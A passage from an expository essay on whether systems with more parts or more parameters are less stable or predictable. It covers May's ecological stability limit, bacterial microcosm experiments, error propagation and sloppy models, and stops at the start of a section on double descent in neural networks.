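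Accepting an approximate answer can also help, depending on how the parts are connected. One can cut a three-dimensional grid into cubes of ten by ten by ten spins and find the ground state of each cube separately, ignoring the one link in ten that runs between cubes. If all links are equally strong, the estimated total energy is wrong by at most a tenth of the links' combined strength, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of cubes. An arbitrary network may not divide into pieces with so few links between them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes OpenAI's proof in October 2026 of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation. One of these problems is equivalent to finding the ground state of a network in which the spins in every linked pair tend to point in opposite directions.

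The ground state may also matter less physically, because a real spin glass may not reach it either. If cooling leaves the material stuck in another low-energy arrangement for years, a physicist needs to know about that arrangement to predict the material's behaviour.

### Trajectories, averages and bounds

Someone who knows the start of the doubling rule to three decimal places cannot predict its value after 20 steps. But for almost every start, the value spends a tenth of its time in each tenth of the range, and its long-run average is 0.5. The start of 0.3 is one of the exceptions, because it leads to a repeating cycle of four values. Chaos prevents long forecasts of the trajectory, but these statistics remain easy to predict.

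The same is true of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. *Prediction* notes that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the pressure on the walls is steady because it depends on the average effect of so many molecules. If they moved independently, the random variation in that average would be roughly one part in three trillion. Weather forecasters also average many forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim report that this extends forecast skill to about 23 days.

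Averages are not always easy to calculate, though. Gu and colleagues proved that the magnetisation of an infinite lattice, which is an average over all its spins, can be undecidable. In a finite system, estimating an average by simulation can take too long if the system rarely moves between regions of its state space. And an average may not be what someone needs. An engineer can use rainfall statistics to choose the size of a storm drain, but they won't tell a couple whether it will rain on their wedding day in six weeks.

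A bound can be enough to show that an event will never happen. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hung from the end of another, can move chaotically. But if it starts from rest and nothing pushes it afterwards, conservation of energy guarantees that its centre of gravity will never rise above its starting height. We can know this without measuring the starting position precisely or simulating the motion.

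## Do systems with more parts become less stable?

A double pendulum can be chaotic with only two moving parts, while the air in an office keeps a steady pressure despite having an enormous number of molecules. The number of parts alone doesn't determine whether a system behaves predictably, but adding parts could still make predictable behavior more or less likely. Ecologists have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly in terms of stability. A system at rest is stable if it returns to that state after any small disturbance.

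### May's condition

Ecologists once expected larger communities to be more stable. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, traces this belief partly to Robert MacArthur's 1955 observation that food webs with more alternative routes for energy were more stable. But in computer experiments in 1970, Gardner and Ashby randomly connected 4, 7 or 10 variables, each stable by itself, and found that the whole system quickly became unstable once the share of possible connections passed a critical level. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, found that the chance of stability in linear systems falls exponentially as state variables are added.

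In 1972 Robert May worked out where the change comes in large systems. Take S species at rest, and let xᵢ be the small amount by which species i is above or below its resting number. May assumed that

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ

The self-damping term −xᵢ returns each species to rest when it is alone. The number aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. The two species interact with probability C. If they don't interact, aᵢⱼ is zero. If they do, it is random, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical size s (strictly, its standard deviation).

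Suppose a disturbance moves every species by about x. Each species then receives pushes from about SC others, each of size sx. Because their signs are random, the pushes mostly cancel, and their sum is typically √(SC) times one push instead of SC times. The total push is therefore about s√(SC)x, while self-damping pulls back with strength x. The disturbance dies out if

s√(SC) < 1

This shortcut assumes that the pushes are unrelated to the movements that cause them. The rigorous argument uses patterns of disturbance that grow or shrink at a constant rate. Each pattern's rate is the real part of a number called an eigenvalue. In a large random system, the eigenvalues fill a disc centred on −1 with radius s√(SC). The patterns all shrink only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which requires the radius to be less than 1, so the condition is the same as the one from the shortcut.

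With 100 species and C = 0.1, each species has about 10 partners, and s must be below 1/√10, or about 0.32, for the community to be stable. With 400 species and the same C, each has about 40 partners, and the limit falls to 0.16. A community with s = 0.2 would be stable only up to 250 species. But if each species still had 10 partners as species were added, the limit would stay at 0.32. In May's model, adding species destabilises a community because it gives the existing species more partners.

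Grouping the interactions can also make a system more likely to be stable. May used Gardner and Ashby's results to compare two kinds of 12-species community with the same number of interactions. Almost none of the communities were stable when the interactions were spread at random, but 35 per cent were stable when the interactions were confined to three separate blocks of four species. These blocks are an extreme case of Simon's near-decomposability, with no coupling between groups.

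*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's model as a counterexample to the idea that complexity by itself makes ecosystems stable. May did not claim that real ecosystems are random. If large ecosystems last, something about their structure must explain it.

### How the type of interaction changes the limit

A system of two species shows why structure matters:

dx/dt = −x + ay

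dy/dt = −y + bx

If the species help each other, with a = b = 1.5, a disturbance that raises both grows at a rate of 0.5. If x is a predator and y its prey, with a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, extra prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey. The disturbance oscillates but shrinks at a rate of 1, however strong the two effects are.

Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, extended this to large networks. When positive and negative effects balance overall, their result amounts to

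s√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1

where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in each interacting pair. In May's random communities ρ is 0. If every pair is a predator and its prey, and the strengths follow a bell curve, ρ is about −0.64 and the limit on s√(SC) rises from 1 to 2.75. If each pair consists of either mutual helpers or competitors, chosen at random, ρ is +0.64 and the limit falls to 0.61.

They also simulated 1,000 communities of each kind at each size and recorded the largest size at which at least half were stable. These are the results for s = 0.25 and C = 0.1:

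| Type of interaction | Largest number of species |
|---|---|
| Mutual help | 41 |
| Mixture of mutual help and competition | 58 |
| Competition | 62 |
| Random | 168 |
| Predator and prey, with a realistic food web | 461 |
| Predator and prey, with random links | 1,201 |

Systems whose parts help each other are the least stable because the effects all have the same sign. They add up in proportion to the number of partners rather than to the square root of that number.

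The realistic food web in the table comes from the niche model, a standard way of generating who eats whom. Allesina and Tang were surprised that its structure reduced stability. They also found that, for a fixed s, having many weak interactions and a few strong ones makes predator-prey systems less stable, because a strong effect in one direction is often paired with a weak one in the other. Real food webs do contain mostly weak interactions, and Allesina and Tang suggest that these may be stabilising in combination with realistic structure, for example if predators with many kinds of prey interact weakly with each. *Weakly interacting species as drivers of ecological stability*, a 2025 experiment with microbes, found that weak and indirect interactions moderated the response of whole communities to disturbance.

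Thorne gives a simple reason why a predator-prey system can grow without limit. Let V be the sum of the squared disturbances. In May's equations, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −2V + 2 Σ (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)xᵢxⱼ

where the sum includes each pair once. If each predator gains exactly as much as its prey loses, every aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ is zero, and V shrinks at the same rate with ten species or ten million. Exact balance is unrealistic, but Thorne shows that the gains and losses can also balance after weighting the species differently. Thorne's method can test a particular food web, including one whose species have different amounts of self-damping. It does not show how many real food webs would pass.

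### Changing interactions and missing species

May's model keeps interactions fixed, but in real systems predators switch prey and the connections between brain cells strengthen and weaken. In *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026) let each interaction drift randomly around zero and calculated a new stability limit, which is always above May's. If the interactions lose most of their correlation with their past values in about the time self-damping takes to act, the limit is 1.53 instead of 1. With s = 0.2 and C = 0.1, a community could then have about 580 species instead of 250. Some pattern of disturbance may be growing at any moment, but the interactions change before it gets far. Slower changes raise the limit less, and as the interactions become fixed, it falls back to May's.

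Other theoretical work from 2026 found more ways for systems to stay stable beyond the limit. *Heterogeneity among and competition between life stages together extend the stability boundary* (2026) divides each species into stages such as young and adult. *Disorder-promoted stability* (2026) finds that differences among the parts can stabilise a network, and that this becomes more likely with more species and links in networks where species mostly help each other.

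May also assumed that a resting state with all the species present exists. *Gardner volumes and self-organization in a minimal model of complex ecosystems* (2026) notes that such states require finely tuned interactions when the community is large. One explanation for large communities is that they are the survivors of a much larger pool of species. If so, a random draw of species is a poor model of a forest, because the species that could not live together have already disappeared.

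### Tests with bacteria

Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues at MIT tested the theory directly in *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* (2022). They assembled communities of 2 to 48 species from a library of 48 bacteria, half from soil and half from worm guts. They varied the strength of interactions through the food supply, using a basic medium either alone or with urea and 5 or 20 grams of glucose per litre. Bacteria with more food grow denser and change the acidity of their surroundings more, which mostly harms their neighbours.

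In bacterial microcosms with few species or weak interactions, all the species coexisted at steady levels. With more species or stronger interactions, some species died out and the rest reached steady levels. With still more species or still stronger interactions, the populations kept fluctuating. Aparicio and Liu (2023), in *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, point out that communities generally lose species before they become unstable.

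The theory behind the experiment needs only the number of species and the statistics of their interactions. *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms*, which describes a later experiment, gives the predicted boundary between steady and unsteady communities as

√S × (standard deviation of strengths) / (1 − average strength) = √2

Here a strength of 1 means that a species harms another as much as it limits itself. If strengths are spread evenly between zero and twice their average, the system becomes unstable above about 96 species when the average is 0.2, but above about 33 when it is 0.3. At that limit, half the species survive, and the formula is the same as May's condition applied to the survivors, with self-damping reduced by the average competition.

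MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* reports that the behaviour of microbial communities can be predicted from the number of species and how strongly they interact. This holds for the broad pattern, but less so near the boundary between steady and fluctuating communities. A follow-up by Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, describes 17 communities that each began with 20 species and the same high food supply. Eight fluctuated and nine became steady, so the starting number of species and the food supply did not determine whether a community fluctuated. The fluctuating communities kept about twice as many species. New species established themselves in 8 of 61 attempts in the fluctuating communities and 1 of 60 in the steady ones.

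The same set of species can also end up in more than one state. The later experiment started communities of 6, 12 or 24 strains from several different mixtures, most dominated by one strain. Some communities always reached the same steady state, while others reached different ones depending on the starting mixture. Predicting the outcome for those others requires knowing the starting mixture as well as which strains are present.

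In the follow-up experiments, the researchers also added a few bacteria of every species each day to imitate migration. In the 2022 team's simulations, communities without migration fluctuated less and lost more species. The human gut holds trillions of microbes, yet it is usually stable unless antibiotics or a drastic change of diet disturb it. Aparicio and Liu ask how close the gut is to the fluctuating regime, which nobody has yet established.

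The pattern of interactions between species seems to protect some laboratory communities. *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms* (2025) reports experiments that left out one of 16 marine bacteria at a time, in eight environments. Leaving one out very rarely led to several other extinctions. A model matched this result when species that were strongly harmed by one neighbour also tended to be strongly harmed by others.

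### Chaos in large systems

A system with an unstable resting state may become chaotic, but it may also settle into another state or repeat a regular cycle that is easy to forecast. May's equations cannot be used to predict which of these will happen, because they describe only small disturbances.

In 1988 the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied large random neural networks in which the outcome is chaos. In a version that Ferraro and colleagues also use, the activity xᵢ of each of N neurons follows

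dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ tanh(gxⱼ)

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so activity cannot grow forever. The connections Jᵢⱼ are random with a typical size of σ/√N, and g sets how sharply a neuron responds. All activity dies away if σg is below 1, but a very large network stays active and chaotic if σg is above 1. Adding neurons does not change this threshold, because the connections become weaker as their number grows.

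In *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems* (2014), Ispolatov, Doebeli and colleagues generated random equations without weakening the interactions in this way. Each state variable's rate of change depended on products of the others, and a damping term kept the values finite. With 3 state variables, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 solutions were chaotic; with about 50, nearly all were.

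They explain this by noting that a stable resting state must resist disturbances in every direction, and adding variables adds directions. For one family of equations, they estimate an 85 per cent chance that a resting state resists disturbances in any given direction. If the directions are independent, which they admit is a strong assumption, a resting state is stable 61 per cent of the time with 3 variables but only about 0.03 per cent with 50. Every variable affected every other, and these effects did not weaken as variables were added, so the results show the combined effect of more parts and more total interaction.

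Ispolatov and colleagues also found that, in large systems, the share of time a variable spent at each level followed the same curve after rescaling, whatever the random coefficients were. *Persistent Chaos in High Dimensions*, a survey of randomly chosen systems, likewise finds that regular behaviour occurs at fewer parameter settings as the number of variables grows. A large system of this kind is therefore almost certain to be chaotic, but its long-run statistics are predictable, as they are for the doubling rule.

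### When more parts make a total steadier

If N households each use 1 kilowatt of electricity on average, with a typical variation of 0.5 kilowatts, their total demand grows in proportion to N. If they vary independently, the ups and downs partly cancel, so the typical variation in the total grows only as √N, and the relative variation is 0.5/√N. Demand therefore varies by 50 per cent for a single household but by 0.5 per cent for a town of 10,000 households.

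A heatwave makes everyone turn on the air conditioning together. If r is the correlation between any two households, the relative variation of the total is

0.5 × √[(1 + (N − 1)r)/N]

| Households | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 15.8% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the town's demand ten times as variable as it would be if households were independent. Adding more households would barely reduce the variation, because it never falls below 0.5√r. Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If one species of grass grows more whenever another grows less, their total growth can be steadier than that of two independent species.

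In the 2025 follow-up, Hu and colleagues found that fluctuations in individual species did not average out, and the total mass of bacteria fluctuated with them. At most nine species survived in each community, and they interacted strongly. By contrast, in *E. coli Microcosms Indicate a Tight Link between Predictability of Ecosystem Dynamics*, Imhof and Schlötterer (2006) found that the spread of a superior strain was mostly random in simple communities but highly predictable in a larger, more complex one.

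May's result and the averaging effect both arise because N random terms add up to about √N times the size of one term. The town's total grows in proportion to N, so the random sum shrinks relative to it. In May's community, self-damping stays the same as species arrive, so the random sum eventually exceeds it and the community becomes unstable, unless the interactions weaken.

How fast interactions weaken as a random system grows therefore determines whether it becomes less stable. In the community with s = 0.2 and C = 0.1, s√(SC) is 0.63 at 100 species. If the community grows to 400 species and s stays the same, s√(SC) rises to 1.26 and the community becomes unstable. If s falls in proportion to 1/√S, as in the 1988 neural network, s√(SC) stays at 0.63. If s falls in proportion to 1/S, as when each part responds only to the average of all the others, s√(SC) drops to 0.32, and the larger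 community is further from instability than the smaller one.

In communities that compete for food, stability also depends on the number of resources. Dalmedigos and Bunin (2020) find in *Dynamical persistence in high-diversity resource-consumer communities* that model communities settle into a steady state when there are fewer surviving species than resources. When there are more surviving species than resources, any steady state is unstable or so delicately balanced that small changes to the model produce lasting fluctuations. To know whether ten more species would destabilise a lake, an ecologist therefore has to find out what they would eat and how strongly they would affect the species already there.

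## Do more parameters make a model's predictions less certain?

Adding ten species to a 20-species lake model raises the number of interaction strengths from 400 to 900, if every species may affect itself and every other. Someone has to measure or guess the 500 new values, and each has an error that passes through the equations into the forecast. But the new species also make the model more like the lake, so the forecast may get better or worse.

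### How errors combine

Suppose a prediction is the product of n quantities, each with an independent error of 20 per cent. To a first approximation, the squares of the percentage errors add, so the total error is 20 × √n per cent. That is 40 per cent for 4 quantities and 100 per cent for 25. If the errors were not independent and 4 quantities were all 20 per cent too high, their product would be 107 per cent too high.

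The approximation leaves out the products of the errors. The exact figure for n quantities is √(1.04ⁿ − 1), which is 41 per cent for 4 quantities and 129 per cent for 25.

The planner William Alonso, in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, explained the general rule to people who forecast traffic and land use. If z depends on several inputs, its error e satisfies

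e² = Σ fᵢ²eᵢ² + 2 Σ fᵢfⱼeᵢeⱼrᵢⱼ

where eᵢ is the error in input i, fᵢ is the change in z when that input rises by one unit, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in two inputs. The second sum includes each pair once, and it is zero if the errors are independent.

The result depends heavily on the arithmetic. Take two inputs, 10 ± 1 and 8 ± 1. Their sum has an error of 8 per cent and their product 16 per cent, but their difference is 2 ± 1.4, an error of 70 per cent. Forecasters often want differences. In one of Alonso's examples, a population is 100 in 1950 and 105 in 1960, and each count may be off by 1. Extending the same growth rate to 1980 gives about 116, with an error of only 3.5 per cent. But the predicted growth after 1960 has an error of about 30 per cent. (Alonso gives 38 per cent, because he does not allow for the 1960 count appearing on both sides of the subtraction.)

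### O'Neill's conjecture

The ecologist R. V. O'Neill is the namesake of the conjecture that a model's total error first falls and then rises as modellers add detail. *A short comment on statistical versus mathematical modelling* (Saltelli, 2019) describes two curves behind this pattern, in which the error from leaving things out falls as the model grows, while the error passed on from uncertain inputs rises. Alonso drew the same curves for models of cities.

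For example, suppose a crop yield is the product of five factors that naturally vary by 60, 40, 25, 10 and 5 per cent. A modeller who leaves a factor out is in effect using its typical value, so its natural variation becomes an error. A modeller who includes it replaces that error with a measurement error. By the first-order rule, the total errors are:

| Factors included | Total error if measurements are off by 10% | Total error if measurements are off by 30% |
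|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% |
| 1 | 49% | 57% |
| 2 | 31% | 50% |
| 3 | 21% | 53% |
| 4 | 21% | 60% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% |

Three or four factors are best when measurements are good, and two are best when they are poor. Alonso reached the same conclusion about countries with poor statistics. Suppose a crude model has an error of 30 per cent where data are good, and a perfect model multiplies five inputs that are each off by 10 per cent. The perfect model is more accurate, with an error of about 22 per cent. Where data are poor, the crude model's error might be 40 per cent, and each input to the perfect model might be off by 20 per cent. The perfect model's error is then about 45 per cent, so the crude model is more accurate.

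Error rises because the modeller uses poor measurements without adjusting for their error. If a factor varies naturally by 10 per cent and its measurement is off by 30 per cent, the best estimate gives the measurement a weight of one tenth and the typical value nine tenths. The error of this estimate is 9.5 per cent, slightly less than the 10 per cent error from ignoring the measurement. If the modeller weights every input this way, adding one never reduces expected accuracy, but the modeller needs to know how large the errors are.

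### Levins's trade-off

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that no model can be as general, realistic and precise as possible all at once. The hare and lynx equations apply to many species and give exact numbers, but they leave out climate and the animals' ages. A detailed model of one fishery may be realistic and precise but of little use for other fish. Levins's claim is a useful rule of thumb rather than a law, because a better measurement can make a model more precise without making it less general or realistic.

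Levins preferred to give up precision. He recommended building several different simple models of the same thing and trusting the conclusions they share, which he called robust theorems. A shared conclusion could still be wrong about a particular lake or forest. Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013) warn that simple models built to demonstrate a principle show at best that the principle is sufficient to produce a phenomenon.

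Alonso gave a numerical example of a version of Levins's idea. If a perfect model multiplies eight inputs, each off by 10 per cent, its error is 28 per cent. Four crude models use two inputs each, and what they omit puts each of them off by a further 40 per cent. The error of their average is still only a little over 20 per cent, provided that they make independent mistakes. If their omissions cause errors with a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is about 32 per cent and the detailed model is better. Modellers with similar training may well make correlated errors because they leave out the same things.

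### Measuring a model's effective dimensions

Modellers often have no data to check a forecast against, for example when they estimate how much a nuclear waste store will leak in the distant future. They can still vary the parameters within plausible ranges and see how widely the output spreads. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, studied how this spread changes as a model grows.

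Instead of counting all the parameters, they used two numbers that they call effective dimensions. The first is the number of influential parameters, meaning those that account for more than 5 per cent of the variance in the output, including their interactions with other parameters. The second is the size of the largest groups of parameters whose interactions one must include to account for 99 per cent of the variance. In a product of four quantities with 20 per cent errors, single parameters account for 94 per cent and pairs supply nearly all the rest, so the second number is 2. For 25 quantities it is 4. (The first number has an odd feature: in a sum of 25 equally important quantities, each accounts for only 4 per cent, so none counts as influential.)

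Puy and colleagues first generated more than two million random functions from 13 basic shapes. The spread of the functions' outputs tended to grow with the number of parameters when parameters could interact in groups of any size, but not necessarily when they could interact only in small groups. With the number of parameters fixed at 15, the spread still grew as larger groups interacted.

They then tested models built for practical use. One follows radioactive material from a waste store through a protective buffer, into the surrounding rock, and on to people who drink contaminated water. The number of influential parameters rises from 1 to 2, then 5, then 6. The spread of the model's predictions grows at every stage, most of all when the material enters the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people receive.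 That would be easier to enforce, but setting a safe limit at the buffer still requires estimating how much of the material will reach people.

Another model estimates how much water farmers need for irrigation. Hydrologists have about 50 equations for one of its steps, and two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. When Puy and colleagues selected between these two at random, the number of influential parameters rose only from 5 to 6, but the model's output varied much more than with either equation alone.

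They also compared three models of the covid epidemic. The most detailed, which included several vaccination strategies, had the widest spread of predictions. But adding a simple vaccination compartment to the most basic model hardly changed the spread of its predictions, even though it raised the effective dimensions. So predictions tend to spread more widely as effective dimensions increase, but not always.

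All these results are about the spread of a model's output, which can differ greatly from its error. A hydrologist who picks one irrigation equation gets a narrower forecast only by ignoring the disagreement between equations. Similarly, fixing an uncertain parameter at a guessed value narrows the output without bringing it closer to the truth. When more detail widens the spread, it may be revealing uncertainty that the simpler model left out. Puy and colleagues' results therefore support a weaker claim than O'Neill's conjecture, which is about error.

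A large model's predictions can also look more certain than they are because modellers have tried too few combinations of parameter values. Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, illustrate this with a cube whose sides represent the ranges of the parameters. With two parameters, the cube is a square, and the largest circle inside it covers 79 per cent of its area. With ten parameters, the largest ball inside the cube fills only 0.3 per cent of it. Modellers who start in the middle and change one parameter at a time never leave this ball, so they never try the combinations in the corners, where interactions tend to matter most. If each run takes days, trying enough combinations may be impossible.

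### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists have tested predictions made from thousands of variables against real outcomes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, such as school grades and whether the family struggled to pay for necessities. The data included almost 13,000 variables for each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

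The best predictions explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. The thousands of extra variables barely improved the best predictions, but they didn't ruin them, because methods that fit a model to data can give unhelpful variables little weight. The results don't show why the outcomes were so hard to predict. The survey may have missed the important causes, there may have been too few families to learn from, or much of what happens to a child may depend on chance.

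### Sloppy models

Fitting parameters together has another advantage over measuring them separately. Mankin, O'Neill and Gardner (1980), in *Analysis of parameter error in a nonlinear model*, randomly varied the parameters of a small model by up to 10 per cent. In relative terms, the output could vary ten times as much as the parameters. Setting limits on the model's acceptable behaviour at four points in time reduced the total error and revealed correlations between the parameters. In Alonso's formula, such correlations can make the second sum negative, so that the errors cancel.

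For example, a tank might leak through two holes, at a litres per minute through one and b through the other. An observer finds from the water level that the total, a + b, is 10 ± 0.1. On a graph of a against b, the pairs that fit this observation lie in a diagonal strip from (0, 10) to (10, 0), about 14 units long and 0.14 wide. The observer cannot tell whether a is 1 or 9, but can predict the total loss over the next hour to within 1 per cent if the rate stays the same.

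A second observer measures each hole separately and gets 5 ± 1 for both. This observer knows a and b far more precisely than the first, but the total much less precisely, at 10 ± 1.4. The first observer's errors cancel in the total because if a is too high, b is too low by almost the same amount. If someone plugs hole a, the first observer can say only that the remaining leak is between 0 and about 10, while the second can still predict 5 ± 1.

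A direction is called stiff if small changes in that direction greatly affect the fit, as they do across the strip, and sloppy if even large changes hardly affect it, as is the case along the strip. With more parameters, the strip becomes an ellipsoid that is long in some directions and thin in others. Each direction has an eigenvalue that measures how quickly the fit gets worse, and the ellipsoid's length in that direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is a million times the smallest, the longest direction is a thousand times as long as the shortest.

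In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. All were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no clear line between important and unimportant parameter combinations. Most combinations also involved many parameters, so a modeller could not simplify the model just by deleting a few.

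One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its builders fitted 48 parameters to only 68 data points. After the fit, the plausible range for every parameter still covered more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made usefully precise predictions about how interventions would affect the cells, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions.

Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how accurately someone would have to measure each parameter separately to match one of these predictions, about the activity of a protein after a drug blocks part of the network. Only 24 parameters affect this prediction, but all of them would have to be accurate to within about 25 per cent. For about 18 of the 24, the prediction would probably be useless if that one parameter could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, even if the other 23 were accurate to within 25 per cent. Fitting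 a model of this kind to the behaviour of the whole system is therefore a much more efficient way to predict that system than measuring the parts one by one.

That comparison assumes the model's equations are correct. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that one pathway in a model may stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell if its parameters are adjusted. Such a model could fit existing data but wrongly predict the result when an experimenter blocks only one of those two pathways.

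### Why so few combinations matter

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues looked for an explanation in physics. They modelled particles moving along a row of sites. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays where it is or hops one, two or three sites in either direction. After one step, the positions of many particles reveal all seven parameters equally well. After many steps, the positions reveal little more than the change in the number of particles, the particles' average drift and how fast they spread out.

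Suppose one kind of particle hops one site at every step, left or right with equal chances. Another kind stays put eight times out of nine and otherwise hops three sites, left or right with equal chances. After one step, the two patterns are completely different. After 100 steps, both kinds have a typical spread of 10 sites, and about 95 per cent of each are within 20 sites of the start. The spread depends on the average squared distance moved per step, which is 1 for both kinds.

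Machta and colleagues found the same thing in a 13-parameter model of a magnet. When they observed fewer and fewer of the magnet's spins, a form of coarse-graining, only two combinations of parameters remained important: the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the outside magnetic field.

Neither model was sloppy when observed in full detail. Sloppiness therefore depends on what people measure as well as on the system, and experiments that isolate each parameter remove it. In these two models, sloppiness comes from the gap in scale between the parts and the observations. Many models of cells have no such clear gap, so the explanation may not apply to them, even though their eigenvalues form a similar pattern. *Invariance before structure* (2026) extends the idea to learned neural networks.

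### The same rhythm from different neurons

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) found many different ways to produce the same behaviour in a small circuit of neurons. A lobster has a group of neurons near its stomach that fire in a regular three-part rhythm. The researchers built a simplified model of this group, with three neurons and seven connections. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection, which made 20,250,000 circuits.

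Of these circuits, 452,516 produced a rhythm that matched recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 features the researchers checked. Every combination of neurons worked with some set of connections, and six of the seven connections could have any of the strengths tested. The seventh was weak in almost every successful circuit, as it is in real lobsters.

Only 2.2 per cent of the circuits were successful. Choosing the parameters independently at random would almost always produce the wrong rhythm, so the parameters do matter, but mainly in combination. Prinz and colleagues also note that fewer circuits might work if they had to keep working when chemical signals changed the neurons' properties, as happens in the animal. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a large database of models is suitable for finding out how much real circuits vary. Golowasch, Goldman and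 colleagues (2002) found direct evidence of some variation. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, they measured three electrical properties of the same neuron in 22 crabs and found that each varied about three- or fourfold.

Because of this variation, a model built from average measurements can behave unlike any of the neurons measured. Golowasch and colleagues generated 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, which determine how easily different electrical currents flow through the cell's membrane. They averaged the conductances of the 164 neurons that fired a single spike in each burst of activity. The neuron built from those averages fired three spikes per burst.

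A neuron fired one spike if either its sodium conductance or one of its potassium conductances was low. On a graph of the two, the one-spike neurons form an L shape, and their average lies outside it. To simplify, suppose a neuron fires one spike if either value is below 3. Neurons with values (1, 9) and (9, 1) both fire one spike, but a neuron with their average values, (5, 5), does not. The same average would have worked for the leaking tank, because the values that work there lie along a straight strip, and (5, 5) also adds up to 10.

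Averaging also worked for the neurons that fired two or more spikes. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several properties in the same cell, because measuring each property in a different cell cannot show how the properties vary together. Saska and Nowotny (2016), in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*, point out that one classical technique often requires separate cells, because many of the drugs it uses have effects that are not fully reversible.

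### When the number of parameters misleads

Three models with 25 parameters each can have very different errors. The first adds up 25 equal quantities, each with an independent 20 per cent error, and its total is off by only 4 per cent. The second multiplies them and is off by 129 per cent. The third also multiplies them, but someone has fitted all 25 together to a measurement of the product that is accurate to 1 per cent. It predicts the product to within 1 per cent even if every parameter is off by a factor of two, but it may be the worst of the three at predicting the product of only the first 12.

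Parameters that have no effect on the data can still bias an analysis if a statistician handles them badly. *Far from Asymptopia* (2022) compares models with 1 to 26 parameters that describe the same data. Its method requires a prior, which assigns weights to the possible parameter values before the data are seen. Adding irrelevant parameters produced a growing bias under the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, but made almost no difference under a prior designed to let the statistician learn as much as possible from the data.

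A modeller can collect many sets of parameters that all fit the data and compare their predictions. If the predictions agree, measuring the parameters more precisely would add little, but if they disagree, the modeller can look for the experiment that would best separate them. This comparison covers only the parameters in the model. If the tank has a third hole above the waterline, every pair of values for a and b that fits the data will give the wrong answer when someone fills the tank to the top.

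## Why can learned models with billions of parameters predict well?

In 1953 the physicist Freeman Dyson showed Enrico Fermi some calculations of how particles called mesons scatter off protons. The results agreed well with Fermi's own measurements. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters Dyson had used, and Dyson said four. As Dyson (2004) recalls in *Nature*, Fermi then quoted the mathematician John von Neumann: "with four parameters I can fit an elephant ...". Fermi was right to be unimpressed, because the theory had matched the data even though it left out quarks, which nobody had discovered yet.

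Large neural networks have billions of parameters, and some fit their training data perfectly. Many of them still predict new data very well, although by von Neumann's standard they should be useless for this.

### Bias and variance

The usual statistical argument against extra parameters is the trade-off between bias and variance, which *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) credits to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a modeller fits a simple model and a flexible model to each of three samples of data. The simple model predicts 7, 8 and 9. Its average is 8, so its bias is −2, and its variance, the average squared distance from its own mean, is 0.7. The flexible model predicts 4, 10 and 16, so it has no bias, but its variance is 24. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, or 4.7 for the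 simple model and 24 for the flexible one.

As a modeller adds parameters, bias usually falls and variance rises, so the error on new data first falls and then rises. O'Neill's conjecture describes a curve of the same shape, but in that case the modeller measures each parameter separately instead of fitting them all together.

### Double descent

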